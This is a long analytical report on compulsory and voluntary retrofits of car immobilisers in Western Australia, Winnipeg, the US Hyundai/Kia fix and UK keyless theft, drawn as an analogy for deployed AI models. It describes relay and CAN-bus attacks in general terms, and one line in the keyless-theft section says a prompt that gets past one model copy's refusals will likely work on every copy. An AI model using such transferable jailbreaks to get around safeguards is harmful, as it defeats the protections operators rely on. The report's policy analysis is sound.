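| 1992 or later | 35 | 25 | 29 |
| All years | 110 | 74 | 29 |

On these figures, a retrofit reduced the risk by 25 to 30 per cent for both older and newer cars, and a newer car with a retrofit was about as safe as one with a factory device. Most of the gap that Potter and Thomas set out to explain therefore seems to come from thieves preferring old cars. An old car with an immobiliser was still about three times as likely to be stolen as a newer car without one.

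Their explanation may still be partly right. The police recovered 93 per cent of the stolen vehicles that had an approved immobiliser, and 86 per cent of those that had none. Most of the immobilisers were retrofitted, so joyriders evidently managed to start quite a few retrofitted cars. On the other hand, some owners probably ignored the law, and some of the "unprotected" cars had voluntary immobilisers. Both would make the retrofit look less effective than it was.

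#### Whether the scheme reduced theft

Vehicle theft in Western Australia fell by 64 per cent from its peak to its low in 2009. Theft across Australia as a whole fell by almost as much, 62 per cent, but not until 2013. Western Australia seems to have gained about four years.

The timing of the initial decline is less convincing. Monthly thefts began to fall in April 1998, after the subsidy was introduced but more than a year before the scheme became compulsory. Morgan and colleagues note that annual thefts had arguably been falling since about 1995, before any scheme existed, and call it debatable whether the law caused the state's earlier decline. Still, every other state reported an increase in theft while Western Australia's was falling. Burglary in Western Australia kept rising until 2002, so whatever was reducing vehicle theft there did not affect crime in general. A 2002 statistical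 study, which Brown summarises, credited the compulsory scheme with reducing vehicle theft by eight per cent a year, through a fall in temporary thefts, the kind associated with joyriding.

The ages of the stolen cars are stronger evidence. In 2000 thieves in Western Australia, like those in the rest of the country, mostly took cars between 10 and 20 years old. By 2008 cars aged 15 to 19 were still the most frequently stolen group in Australia as a whole, but in Western Australia the most frequently stolen group was cars less than five years old. A law that protected old cars in one state could explain that difference better than a general decline in crime could. But car theft in Western Australia rose by about 15 per cent between 2008 and 2013, so protecting the old cars did not end the problem.

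Potter and Thomas also report that the share of stolen vehicles recovered fell from 92 per cent in the year to May 1998 to 77 per cent in the first half of 2001. They conclude that the scheme had deterred joyriders more than professionals. This is plausible, but the drop is probably exaggerated. The share for 2000 was still 88 per cent, and cars stolen in 2001 had less time to turn up.

### Winnipeg: the most-stolen models first

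Winnipeg, a city of nearly 700,000 people in the province of Manitoba, had the highest rate of vehicle theft in North America from 2003 to 2007. Nearly all of it was joyriding. The police recovered about 95 per cent of the cars, most of them within a day. Thieves favoured Chryslers from the early 1990s, which children as young as ten could steal. A Plymouth Voyager built between 1990 and 1994 had a one in seven chance of being stolen in a given year.

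No independent evaluation of the compulsory immobilisers seems to exist. The fullest account is *The Winnipeg Auto Theft Suppression Strategy*, which the Manitoba Auto Theft Task Force (2009) wrote about its own programme and entered for a policing award. It compares thefts before and after each measure, without a control group.

The strategy began in September 2005 with two main measures. Probation officers and police monitored about 200 young offenders, seeing each one every day and telephoning every three hours. The public insurer, Manitoba Public Insurance, offered free immobilisers to owners of the most vulnerable cars. Thefts fell at first but rose by 26 per cent in the first quarter of 2006.

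Owners eventually had free immobilisers installed in 63,000 vehicles, but a thief who could not start one Dodge Caravan could still find another down the street without the device. Since the immobilisers were free, price was not the only thing that put owners off. In September 2007 Manitoba made immobilisers compulsory for the models most at risk, including any with at least a one in 100 chance of theft in a year. Owners could not register or re-register these vehicles without one.

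The city's main newspaper called the policy an abuse of power, and a columnist warned that the devices would ruin people's cars. The insurer trained and certified the installers, had an independent body monitor them and set up a telephone line for complaints. By May 2009 about 85 per cent of the most vulnerable vehicles had an immobiliser, and the task force says that thieves had not defeated any of them, though they had taken a few immobilised cars by using the keys. If that is right, retrofitted immobilisers can work well when somebody checks the installation, which supports Potter and Thomas's suspicion that installation matters.

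#### The thieves change models

As the Chryslers gained protection, thieves moved on to other makes. The ten most vulnerable models of 2003 to 2005 were all Chrysler products. The 2007 list had no Chryslers, and seven of its ten models came from General Motors. The Cadillac Escalade of 2000 to 2004 topped that list, with a one in six chance of being stolen. Many of these newer vehicles already had a factory immobiliser, Passlock II, but experienced thieves had worked out how to beat it and taught their friends.

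The province responded with a second list in September 2008 and gave owners a year to comply. By the spring of 2009, before the second round had finished, the task force running the programme had seen no serious shift to other vehicles. It predicted that none would follow, because the remaining models were so varied, and most so uncommon, that thieves would get little practice on any one of them.

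#### What caused the fall

Thefts fell by 29 per cent in 2007, by 42 per cent in 2008 and by another 34 per cent in the first four months of 2009. By then they were 76 per cent below their 2004 level. The task force reports that no other Canadian city had a fall nearly as large. Attempted thefts kept rising until 2008 while completed thefts fell, which is a sign of effective security. This pattern had been barely visible in the British crime surveys.

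Several other things changed at the same time. The police stolen-car unit gained five officers, and its arrests rose from 180 in 2005 to 424 in 2008. Supervision of young offenders became stricter. Canada also began to require immobilisers in all new cars in September 2007, the same month as Manitoba's rule, although this could have protected only a small part of the fleet by 2009.

The dates suggest that compulsory immobilisers did not start the decline. Thefts over the whole of 2007 were down by 29 per cent, although the rule covered only the last four months of that year and owners had a year to comply. Burglary and robbery also fell, which the task force describes as a wider benefit of the programme and attributes to the supervision and the work of probation staff. That is reasonable, since an immobiliser cannot stop a burglar, but it also means that supervision must have contributed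 to the fall in car theft.

A few prolific thieves had a large effect on the number of cars stolen, and arresting one could reduce thefts faster than any immobiliser campaign. A police supervisor compared the number of cars stolen each day in 2006 with how many of the city's 50 worst offenders were at large, and found that the two rose and fell together. In 2007 the police arrested a man who specialised in 1998 Ford Windstars and had stolen an estimated 100 of them. Thieves took 35 Windstars in the three weeks before his arrest and none in the three weeks after.

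An outside consultant who evaluated the supervision judged that the strategy had met its target, but did not separate the effect of the supervision from that of the immobilisers. Statistics Canada, in *Motor vehicle theft in Canada, 2007*, says that programmes aimed at young people, such as those in Winnipeg and Regina, may explain some of the recent decline. The theft rate halved between 1997 and 2007 in Regina, whose supervision scheme Winnipeg had studied and adapted. Immobilisers probably account for a good part of the drop in 2008, when most of the first compulsory installations took place and thefts fell fastest, but the data are insufficient to calculate their share.

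### Three levers

A government that wants to protect existing cars can require protection on all of them at once, only when they are resold, or only on the models most at risk. West Germany required it on all cars, which was the quickest approach and left thieves with no unprotected cars to turn to. Morgan and colleagues compare this with a lock that Apple added to iPhones in 2013, in a software update that reached almost 80 per cent of them within three months. Thefts from the person in England and Wales rose by seven per cent in the year before the update and fell by 24 per cent in the year after. Protecting everything at once is easiest when the protection is cheap and somebody can install it on a very large scale. Even then, thieves may move to a different product, as some car thieves probably did when they turned to mopeds.

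A duty to fit protection at resale spreads the work over several years and applies when people are already spending money on a car. But it never reaches an owner who keeps the same car until it is scrapped.

Targeting the most-stolen models takes far fewer devices. This approach suits a crime in which thieves concentrate on a few types of car, but it requires good theft records, and officials must be willing to revise the list when thieves change their habits. Manitoba had an unusual advantage because every owner in the province had to buy insurance from the same public company, which paid for the thefts and so had a reason to pay for the immobilisers. The strategy cost about 52 million Canadian dollars, mostly for the devices, and by 2009 the company estimated that it had saved 59 million.

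Western Australia and Manitoba both enforced the rule through vehicle registration, when officials could require an immobiliser. No such register exists for downloaded copies of AI models.

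## Hyundai and Kia: a software fix for cars already sold

In February 2023 Hyundai and Kia began offering American owners a free software update for about 8.3 million cars built without an immobiliser. The update was voluntary, with no registration rules like those that Western Australia and Manitoba relied on. The offer is therefore a test of how far a manufacturer can protect cars already sold when the retrofit is free but optional.

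### How the gap arose

Most carmakers in the United States adopted immobilisers long before Hyundai and Kia did. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, published the figures below in *Hyundais, Kias are easy targets amid boom in vehicle thefts* (2022) and *Anti-theft software tamps down viral theft trend targeting Hyundai, Kia vehicles* (2024).

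| Model year | Hyundai and Kia models with a standard immobiliser | Other makers' models |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 17% | 92% |
| 2015 | 26% | 96% |
| 2022 | 84% | 96% |

The percentages are shares of models, so a best-selling model counts the same as one that sells few cars. The Minnesota Attorney General's *Attorney General Ellison leads multistate settlement with Hyundai and Kia* (2025) gives the 2015 figures as shares of vehicles sold, which seems to be a misreading.

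The two companies knew how to fit immobilisers, since they put them in cars sold in Canada and Mexico, as Minnesota attorney general Keith Ellison pointed out (Dura, 2025, *Hyundai and Kia on the hook for $500 million-plus*). Canada had required them in new cars since 2007. In the United States, both companies answered criticism by saying their cars met federal safety standards, which evidently did not require immobilisers. The cars without them were mostly the cheaper versions, which had a metal key instead of a start button. Hyundai made immobilisers standard on everything it built after 1 November 2021, and Kia did the same during the 2022 model year.

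### Ten quiet years, then a surge

For most of a decade the missing immobilisers made little difference. Until 2020, owners of Hyundais and Kias made theft claims about as often as other car owners, according to *Reductions in Hyundai and Kia comprehensive losses* (Huang, 2025), a study for the Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), which collects insurers' claims data. Few thieves seem to have known how easy the cars were to steal.

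Theft claims began to rise in mid-2020, and from 2021 people posted videos on social media showing how to steal the cars. In Wisconsin, one of the first states affected, insurers paid out more than 30 times as much for thefts per insured Hyundai or Kia in 2021 as in 2019. Thieves in Minneapolis and Saint Paul stole 384 cars of the two makes in 2021 and 3,293 in 2022. Nationally, the rate of theft claims for the two makes was more than 11 times as high in the second half of 2023 as in the first half of 2020.

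Most of the thefts were joyriding. Darrell Russell, a former car theft investigator, was a director at the National Insurance Crime Bureau, a non-profit that combats insurance crime. He told IIHS that thieves probably abandoned most of the cars, because starting them did too much damage for them to be easy to resell. Even so, the Minneapolis authorities linked stolen Hyundais and Kias to 265 road accidents, 36 robberies, 13 shootings and five homicides in 2022.

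Social media may not deserve all the blame. P. Jeffrey Brantingham, of the University of California, Los Angeles, and colleagues studied the city's police records in a paper published in the *International Journal of Forecasting* in 2026. *Hyundai & Kia Thefts Were Not Just for Kia Boys* (Walford, 2026) reports that they found thefts of one model, the Hyundai Sonata, climbing sharply from February 2021. The rise in thefts helped to predict later Google searches for "Kia Boys", the nickname of the young thieves in the videos, but the reverse was not true. The researchers suspect that knowledge of how to steal the cars spread by word of mouth, though they do not rule out some influence from the videos. Their result may not hold elsewhere, since in Minneapolis and Saint Paul the big increase came in 2022, when the videos had been circulating for a year.

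### What the update does

At first, the companies worked with police departments to supply steering-wheel locks, and in October 2022 Hyundai began selling a security kit. A free software update followed four months later. It lengthens the alarm from 30 seconds to a minute and prevents the car from starting unless a key is in the ignition, according to *Hyundai and Kia Launch Service Campaign to Prevent Theft*, published by the American road safety regulator, NHTSA. Owners had to take the car to a dealer, who also put a sticker in the window to deter thieves.

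Unlike a transponder immobiliser, the update protects the car only if the driver locks the doors with the key fob. IIHS points out that many people habitually use the switch on the door handle instead, which leaves the updated car unprotected. Immobilisers that drivers had to activate had already performed poorly in Australia.

Some cars could not take the software because they had no alarm for it to work with. The companies offered those owners a metal part that shields the ignition. The Minnesota Attorney General puts these cars at roughly a fifth of the total. According to other published counts, about 8.3 million cars were eligible for the software and just over 600,000 for the metal part, which would make the share about seven per cent.

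### The insurance study

The best evidence on the update is Huang's study, which covers 2023 and 2024. Hyundai and Kia gave HLDI the identification number of every eligible car from model years 2011 to 2022 and, for updated cars, the date of the update. Huang matched these numbers to insurance records and compared claims per year of insurance for updated and non-updated cars. A car updated during the period counted as non-updated until the date of its update.

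The comparison adjusts for the car's make, model and model year, the state where the owner kept it and how many vehicles there were per square mile. It also adjusts for the driver's age, sex and marital status, the part of any claim that the policyholder had to pay, the insurer's risk category and the calendar month. For Hyundai theft claims the model's estimate of the update's effect, on a logarithmic scale, is −0.6175. The percentage change is therefore:

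exp(−0.6175) − 1 = −0.46

That is a fall of 46 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 45 to 47. The Dutch estimate for factory immobilisers is also 46 per cent, but this is a coincidence. Only the Dutch figure allows for thefts shifted to other cars. The full results are below.

| Type of claim | Hyundai | Kia | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of any kind | down 46% | down 45% | down 46% |
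| Theft of the whole vehicle | down 52% | down 52% | down 52% |
| Vandalism | up 55% | up 45% | up 50% |

The first row includes thefts of parts and belongings, which the update was not meant to prevent, so a larger fall in the second row is to be expected. But the second row is an imperfect measure of joyriding. Most insurers do not tell HLDI what was stolen, so it classes a claim as a whole-vehicle theft if the payment was close to the car's value. If a joyrider dumps a car with a broken window and a damaged steering column, the claim will usually be much smaller and appear only in the first row.

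Vandalism claims probably rose because thieves broke into updated cars, failed to start them and left the damage behind. If so, many thieves either missed the window sticker or did not believe it. In the second half of 2023, all Hyundais and Kias together had 11.7 theft claims and 9 vandalism claims per 1,000 insured cars a year. Applying Huang's percentages to those rates suggests that the update prevented about five theft claims per 1,000 cars and added four or five vandalism claims. This calculation is rough because the rates already include some updated cars. Owners still benefit, since repairing a window costs much less than replacing a car. Other people benefit more, because they are less likely to be hit by a stolen car.

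### Who chose to update

Owners chose whether to get the update, and those who did may differ from those who did not in ways that insurers do not record. An owner who books a dealer appointment to prevent a theft is probably also more likely to park under a street light and lock the doors. That would make the update look more effective than it is.

The timing of updates could also exaggerate the effect. If thieves take a car and the owner has it updated after getting it back, the theft counts against the non-updated group, and later months without a theft count in favour of the updated group.

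Other owners probably had the update because they lived where theft was most common, which would hide some of its benefit. The District of Columbia had the highest rate of Hyundai theft claims in the country, after the study's adjustments, and was among the places with the highest take-up. Huang's model allows for differences between states but not between neighbourhoods. The estimate is also lower because the updated group includes drivers who never used the fob to arm the system. The 46 per cent figure therefore reflects how people actually used the update, and a driver who always locks the car with the fob should be better protected.

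It is hard to say which of these biases is largest. Updated Hyundais had fewer theft claims than non-updated ones in every month of the study, and the same was true of Kias except in the first month, when hardly any had the software. Careful owners are unlikely to account for all of such a large and consistent difference, but the narrow confidence interval reflects only the number of claims, so it understates the uncertainty.

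### Why thefts of other cars fell as well

By December 2024, the rate of theft claims for eligible cars had fallen from its mid-2023 peak by 71 per cent for Hyundai and 68 per cent for Kia. The update cannot directly account for most of that fall. If 41 per cent of cars had the update and it cut their claims by 46 per cent, the overall rate would fall by about 19 per cent. Even if 68 per cent of cars had the update, which is Hyundai's own figure, the overall rate would fall by only 31 per cent.

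Claims for cars without the update also fell, especially in the second half of 2024, whereas displacement would have raised them. Huang suggests that publicity about the update put thieves off both makes, because they could not be sure which cars would start. Dutch researchers found no similar benefit to older cars when immobilisers arrived in the 1990s, but there had been no nationwide publicity campaign to tell Dutch thieves that a particular make had become harder to steal. Joyriding in Hyundais was also a fashion, and Matt Moore of HLDI predicted in 2024 that thefts would decline as "the fad gets stale".

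Car theft was also falling across the country. Thieves took about 1.02 million vehicles in 2023, 850,000 in 2024 and 659,880 in 2025, according to National Insurance Crime Bureau figures in Claims Journal's *Hyundai, Kia's Anti-Theft Measures Fuel Steep Dip in US Vehicle Thefts* and Carrier Management (2026). Hyundais and Kias made up 21 per cent of the total in 2023 and 14 per cent in 2025. These figures imply that thefts of the two makes fell by about 57 per cent over two years, and thefts of all other makes by about 30 per cent. Whatever reduced thefts of other makes may well have reduced thefts of Hyundais and Kias too.

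Experts told Claims Journal that the national fall in car thefts was due to a better supply of spare parts, police action against theft rings and fewer black-market sales. These explanations apply to people who steal cars for money, and do not explain why teenagers would stop stealing Kias for joyrides.

The estimated benefit of the update has shrunk with each study. HLDI's first, of claims up to December 2023, found 53 per cent fewer theft claims and 64 per cent fewer whole-vehicle thefts among updated cars. The second found 48 per cent fewer theft claims, and the third 46 per cent. Theft of non-updated cars must therefore have fallen faster than theft of updated ones. Huang reads the shrinking difference as good news, because it could mean that thieves were losing interest in the two makes, though an equal loss of interest in updated and non-updated cars would have left the percentage difference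 unchanged. Theft of non-updated cars could have fallen faster because it had much further to fall, or because some thieves had learned to get past the update. The insurance data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

### How many cars have the update

Published figures for take-up range from 22 per cent to 73 per cent, mostly because they are percentages of different totals. Comparing them directly makes take-up appear to have fallen in the second half of 2024.

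| Date | Source | Take-up | Percentage of what |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | HLDI | Hyundai 30%, Kia 28% | Eligible cars in insurers' records |
| July 2024 | The carmakers | About 60% | "Eligible vehicles" |
| December 2024 | HLDI | Hyundai 41%, Kia 40% | Eligible cars in insurers' records, including some since scrapped |
| December 2024 | HLDI | Hyundai 22%, Kia 25% | All cars of the affected models, including those that did not need the update |
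| December 2024 | HLDI | Hyundai 42–73%, Kia 27–67%, depending on the state | Eligible cars that still had insurance |
| March 2025 | Hyundai | 68% | "Vulnerable vehicles" |

There is little dispute about how many cars were updated. Valdes-Dapena, in *Hyundai and Kia models topped US auto theft rankings last year*, quotes Kia as saying in 2024 that more than 1.1 million of its cars had the software, and HLDI counted 1.16 million at the end of that year. For Hyundai, HLDI counted 1.44 million. If that was 68 per cent of the vulnerable cars, Hyundai must have put the total at only about 2.1 million. HLDI listed 3.5 million eligible Hyundais, and the regulator originally estimated 3.8 million. Hyundai was probably leaving out cars it thought had been scrapped.

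That would be reasonable, since scrapped cars can't be stolen. HLDI's figures for cars still insured are the most useful guide to how many cars on the road are protected, and they suggest that about half had the update after nearly two years. Even these figures probably overstate uptake, because people who have stopped insuring an old car against theft seem unlikely to take it to a dealer for an update.

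The software fix reached half of the cars in two years, much faster than waiting for old cars to be scrapped. In Britain, the number of unprotected vehicles took five years to halve after 1997. Compulsion was much faster than the voluntary fix, and in Manitoba it put immobilisers in about 85 per cent of the most vulnerable vehicles in under two years. The fix was free, so price cannot explain the shortfall among American owners, but they did have to hear about the offer, believe that it concerned them and give up part of a day.

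### The forecast to 2042

According to Walford, Brantingham and colleagues forecast that thefts of the most vulnerable Hyundais and Kias in Los Angeles will stay above normal until at least 2042 and become negligible only between 2043 and 2050. They estimate that thefts of 2011 to 2019 Sonatas peaked around 2024 and will total nearly 16,000.

They based the forecast on two older cars that were once easy to steal. Toyota began fitting the Camry with an anti-theft chip in 1992, and Honda did the same with the Civic in 2001. The new versions were much harder to steal, but thieves kept stealing the old ones for another 20 to 30 years, until few were left. The last vulnerable Sonata dates from 2019, so if the thefts ended in 2042, they would have continued for 23 years after that. Van Ours and Vollaard estimate that a car fleet takes about 25 years to replace, which gives a similar date.

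The forecast is consistent with the steep fall in insurance claims, because thefts can be well below their peak and still above normal. In December 2024, eligible Hyundais and Kias still had 10 or 11 theft claims per 1,000 insured cars a year, compared with fewer than three for all makes. But the Civic and the Camry are a good guide only if most Sonatas stay as easy to steal as the old Civics did. If an effective repair reached most of the remaining cars, thefts would return to normal sooner than forecast.

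The weekly counts in Walford's account need more caution. They put thefts of Sonatas in Los Angeles at about 37 a week before the pandemic and about 91 a week after the surge. Totals in Crosstown's *Auto thefts in Los Angeles hit highest count in nearly two decades* (2024) imply that thieves took around 15,700 cars of all makes in 2019, so 37 Sonatas a week would have been about one theft in eight. Yet *Multi-Scale Spatio-Temporal Exploratory Analysis of Urban Vehicle Theft* (Jobanputra, Mohler and colleagues, 2026), which uses police records, found that Hyundais of every model made up only 1.6 per cent of the city's thefts between 2015 and 2019. Their share rose to 7.7 per cent in 2021 and 2022, and Kia's rose from 1.5 to 9.5 per cent. The weekly counts probably include more than stolen Sonatas. The forecast total of 16,000 is easier to believe, as it works out at roughly 14 a week between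 2021 and 2042.

#### Why the risk moves to poorer districts

Brantingham expects thefts to shift from middle-class districts to poorer ones as the cars age. People with money replace their cars sooner, and the old ones are sold used to people who keep them until they wear out. The researchers point to a similar shift in Vancouver between 2003 and 2013.

The cars will move to places where theft is already more common. Jobanputra and colleagues analysed 521,098 thefts in Los Angeles between 2000 and 2022. They found that a district with a ten per cent higher median income had about 10.6 per cent fewer thefts, after adjusting for population, land area and the number of household vehicles. Their analysis is descriptive and cannot show why.

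Insurance data will probably miss more of these thefts as the cars age. HLDI's figures cover only cars insured against theft, and owners often drop that cover when a car is no longer worth much. Some owners of the affected models could hardly get insurance at all. In ten years, the claims data might show almost none of these thefts while police in the poorest districts are still recording many of them.

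### The second repair

In December 2025 the attorneys general of 35 states announced a settlement with Hyundai and Kia. The companies agreed to fit a free zinc-reinforced shield around the ignition of any car from model years 2011 to 2022 built without an immobiliser, including cars that already had the software. They also agreed to put immobilisers in all future cars sold in the United States and to pay up to $4.5 million to owners whose cars thieves had damaged.

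According to Dura, about nine million eligible cars had been sold. *Hyundai, Kia to Address Theft Vulnerability by Upgrading 4 Million Vehicles*, a Cars.com article, puts the number at 4 million, which may again exclude cars no longer on the road. The companies estimated that fitting the part to every eligible car could cost more than $500 million, or about $55 a car on the higher count and $125 on the lower. Van Ours and Vollaard put the cost of a factory immobiliser at 50 euros, so the companies probably saved little or nothing by leaving it out, even before counting the software campaign and the lawsuits.

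Unlike the software, the shield works however the driver locks the doors. The states wanted it because, they alleged, thieves often got past the update. The Washington State Attorney General says they did so easily. These are claims by one side in a legal dispute, and the companies maintained that the software blocked the method in the videos. However, one man at the press conference said thieves had taken his car nine times, seven of them after the software fix. In June 2026 the website AutoSpies passed on another site's report that a thief had taken an updated Hyundai Tucson (*Kia Boys Apparently Have Found A Way Around Anti Theft Updates*, 2026).

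Stories like these confirm that people can steal updated cars, as the insurance data had already shown. But the driver may not have armed the software, in which case the thief didn't have to defeat it. That distinction matters more to an engineer than to the owner, who has lost the car either way.

It is too early to tell how well the second repair is working, and neither company seems to have published figures for how many owners have accepted it. In July 2026 the Colorado State Patrol warned Hyundai and Kia drivers in the south-west of the state that thefts were increasing (Blyn, 2026, *New data shows increased Kia, Hyundai thefts in southwestern Colorado*). Owners have one year from the date of the companies' notice to get the shield fitted, so for most of them the offer will expire in early 2027, about 15 years before Brantingham and colleagues expect thefts in Los Angeles to return to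 normal.

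## Keyless theft: factory-fitted protection that thieves learned to defeat

The Hyundais and Kias that young Americans stole had no immobiliser. In Britain nearly every vehicle has had one since about 2010, yet theft there began to rise again after 2013 as thieves learned to start protected cars. *Organised Vehicle Theft in the UK* (Glantz, Williams and Greig, 2025), a study for the defence and security think tank RUSI, puts the increase at 75 per cent in a decade.

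### Three counts of the rise

Britain has three main counts of stolen vehicles. Police records include thefts from businesses but leave out any theft that nobody reports. The Crime Survey for England and Wales asks people in private households about crimes against them, whether or not they told the police. The DVLA, which registers vehicles, keeps a list of those reported stolen.

| Count | Near the low point | Later figures |
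|---|---|---|
| Police records, England and Wales | 75,330 (2013) | 130,119 (2022/23); 129,159 (2023/24) |
| Crime survey, England and Wales | 58,000 (2014) | about 100,000 (year to June 2024); 96,000 (year to June 2025) |
| DVLA, United Kingdom | – | 102,240 (2024); 90,625 (2025) |

The police figure for 2022/23 was 73 per cent above the 2013 figure, and the RAC, a motoring organisation, describes it as a 15-year high. Better recording can inflate police figures, but the survey does not depend on the police, and its estimate rose by about two thirds. The survey's rise may have started later, since Bodyshop Magazine's *Nearly 100,000 vehicle thefts reported in a year* puts the estimate for 2016/17 at 58,000, the same as for 2014. Even at the recent high, police recorded only 22 per cent as many thefts as in 1993.

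Theft has since begun to fall. Recamara (2026), in *DVLA data shows sharp drop in UK car thefts in 2025*, reports that thefts of private cars fell by 13 per cent in 2025, to 53,629. What Car?'s *The most stolen cars in the UK* gives a slightly higher DVLA figure, 54,830. DVLA totals are always lower than police totals. According to Wheels Within Wales, this is probably because the police must confirm each theft report, and the system automatically deletes unconfirmed ones.

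Police recorded 312,231 vehicle offences in the year to June 2026, down seven per cent, according to the latest Office for National Statistics (ONS) release, published in October 2026. That total also includes thefts from vehicles, so it does not show how many vehicles were stolen.

The survey also records how thieves got in. They manipulated the signal from a remote locking device in 13 per cent of vehicle thefts in 2018/19 and 58 per cent in 2023/24, according to a law firm's analysis reported by Nation.Cymru. Police Professional's *Electronic devices used in vehicle thefts to be banned* gives 40 per cent for 2022/23. The survey finds few stolen vehicles each year, so each percentage is rough, but sampling error is unlikely to explain such a large increase. The percentages measure how thieves entered the car, as ONS explains, and do not show how they started the engine.

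### Broken ciphers and keyless entry

A transponder key uses a cipher, a mathematical method of scrambling messages, to prove to the car that it is the right key without revealing its secret to anyone listening in. *A Critical Roadmap to Driver Authentication via CAN Bus* (Kidmose, Kidmose and Zou, 2025) lists three widely used immobiliser ciphers that researchers broke, in 2005, 2012 and 2013. Most manufacturers had relied on weak ciphers of their own design, perhaps because of cost and the limited computing power of the chip in a key. Once somebody has broken the cipher, it may be possible to copy the key.

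The 1995 European directive sets a minimum number of codes, but this offers little protection against a thief who can work out the code instead of guessing it.

Keyless entry, which lets a driver open and start the car with the key still in a pocket, then created another weakness. Many such systems check that the car can communicate with the key, but not that the key is nearby, so thieves can relay the signals between a car in the street and a key inside the house. A stronger cipher does not prevent this, because the real key sends the correct responses. Kidmose and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers tested this kind of attack on ten vehicles from eight manufacturers and were able to unlock and start vehicles.

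Cars that need a key in the ignition are much less exposed to this attack. A new keyless car could therefore be easier to steal this way than the older model it replaced, even though both had immobilisers that met the legal standard.

Thieves can also steal a car without the key's signal by connecting to the network that links the car's computers and sending messages that imitate a valid key. The network's design dates from 1983 and includes no check on who is sending a message.

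### One flaw, many cars

Cars from the same production run have the same electronics and software, so a method that defeats one will normally defeat the rest. It can also work on other makes, because competing manufacturers buy parts from the same suppliers. IEEE Spectrum's *Security Researchers Crack Popular Anti-Theft Protection for Cars* reports that Audi, Fiat, Honda, Volkswagen and Volvo all used the transponder whose cipher researchers broke in the last of the three cases. Legal action by Volkswagen and the defence company Thales delayed publication of the research for about three years. Such a delay gives manufacturers time to improve new cars, but it does not by itself protect the cars already on the road.

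Finding such a flaw takes rare skill, but once one person has found it, somebody can build the method into a device and sell it to thieves who don't know how it works. According to RUSI's *The hi-tech crime gangs who can ship a stolen car abroad* (2025), Glantz said that gangs had "shopping lists" of makes and models, and technology designed for particular vehicles.

The same reasoning should apply to AI models, since every copy of a model version has the same weights. A prompt that gets past one copy's refusals will probably work on the others, unless an operator has added further safeguards.

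### A different crime from joyriding

Organised crime, rather than a return of joyriding, may explain the rise in theft. Richard Billyeald of Thatcham Research, which tests vehicle security and works with insurers and carmakers, said in Honest John's *International scale of UK's stolen vehicle problem revealed* (2025) that casual theft and joyriding had "all but disappeared" and that organised gangs had taken over. The NVCRP, a partnership set up to reduce vehicle crime, also describes a shift from local opportunists to groups that steal expensive cars to order and move them across borders.

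Recovery figures support this view. QuestGates, a firm that analyses DVLA data, found that 45 per cent of cars stolen in 2025 were later recovered, compared with around 60 per cent in the early 1990s. That is about 24,000 cars, whereas 60 per cent of all vehicle thefts recorded in 1993 would have been nearly 360,000. The two counts cover different vehicles, and the DVLA misses some thefts, but joyriding must have fallen greatly even if every recovered car had been taken for a joyride. Most of them probably weren't, because they took nearly 26 days on average to turn up. In Winnipeg, where joyriding was the main problem, the police found most stolen cars within a day.

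It is less clear which cars thieves now prefer. What Car? says most of the cars stolen in 2025 were only a couple of years old. QuestGates says the most-stolen models, led by the Ford Fiesta, Volkswagen Golf and Ford Focus, were about eight years old on average. It takes their age as a sign that thieves wanted them for parts. Neither pattern seems to closely resemble that of the early 1990s, when the typical target was a ten-year-old car that almost anybody could start.

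The objection is therefore largely right. Immobilisers have become much less effective against professionals, though they still seem to stop the casual thieves they were best at stopping in the 1990s. Even in 2014, when tools to defeat immobilisers were already on sale, Morgan and colleagues found that London cars from the 1980s, which made up less than two per cent of the cars on the road, had higher theft rates than newer ones.

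### Why the tools had not spread by 2016

When Morgan and colleagues published their report in January 2016, thieves could already buy devices to defeat immobilisers online, yet theft was close to its lowest level for decades. Recorded thefts had just risen by three per cent, but mainly because of motorcycles and scooters, which thieves can carry away without starting the engine. The researchers suggested four possible reasons why so few people were using the new tools:

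- There were fewer people who wanted to steal cars.
- The price of the tools, and the need to buy them in advance, deterred opportunists.
- Other security, such as CCTV and number-plate cameras, made theft unattractive.
- Word had not spread yet.

The researchers were most worried by the possibility that word had not yet spread, because theft might rise once experienced thieves passed their knowledge on to casual ones. Theft did rise, as did the share involving signal manipulation, so word evidently spread. But it seems to have spread mainly among organised thieves, and the rise in casual theft that the researchers feared has not happened.

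Price may be part of the explanation. Auto Express' *Keyless car theft device being sold online for £20k* reports that gangs were paying more than £20,000 for some devices. A gang that exports luxury cars can soon recover that sum, but a teenager who wants to drive around for an evening cannot. But Kidmose and colleagues put the cost of basic relay equipment at between 100 and 1,000 dollars, which some amateurs could afford. The need to plan ahead may matter more, since joyriders often decide on the spot.

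A fall in the number of would-be joyriders would also fit the recovery figures. But thefts of Hyundais and Kias in the United States soared once young people learned an easy method that needed no special equipment. This suggests that, at least there, we can't rely on a shortage of willing thieves.

The evidence for CCTV and number-plate cameras is the weakest. In 2014/15 only five per cent of recorded vehicle thefts in England and Wales led to a charge, and the police closed 86 per cent without identifying a suspect. The head of Jaguar Land Rover's British business later said in Auto Express' *Land Rover’s theft problems subside as stolen car numbers hit three-year low* that under half a per cent of car crimes lead to a charge, though his figure may cover a wider range of offences. Cameras also cannot flag a stolen car if the system has deleted the report of its theft.

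### Updates for cars already sold

Jaguar Land Rover (JLR) makes the Range Rover, one of the cars most associated with organised theft in Britain. In 2018 it introduced ultra-wideband radio, which prevents relay attacks by measuring how far away the key is. But thieves also hacked the keyless system to start the engine without the key. JLR responded with a free update for cars built from 2018 onwards, and owners had to get it from a retailer.

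JLR (2023) reported in November that more than 65,000 cars had the update, and that thefts of Range Rovers and Range Rover Sports built between 2018 and 2022 had fallen by more than 40 per cent. Unlike the American insurance study of Hyundais and Kias, the announcement does not compare updated cars with others. JLR also did not say in it how many cars were eligible, so the take-up rate is unknown.

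Outside figures also show thefts falling. Thefts of Range Rover Sports of all ages fell by 29 per cent in 2023, according to government data cited by Fortune (2024). In 2025 thefts of Land Rovers fell by almost 30 per cent, more than twice as fast as thefts of private cars in general. Some thieves may just have switched to other models, since PistonHeads reports that thefts of the Land Rover Discovery Sport rose by 15 per cent in 2023.

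JLR's newest cars were much harder to steal, but thieves may have been starting to learn how to steal them too. In December 2023, JLR's *New bespoke insurance for Range Rover clients* (2023) reported that 22 of the 25,600 new Range Rovers and Range Rover Sports on the road had been stolen since January 2022, or just under 0.1 per cent. By June 2024, JLR (2024) put the share at 0.2 per cent. Both figures are cumulative, so some increase was likely, but the share had roughly doubled in six months after taking almost two years to reach its earlier level.

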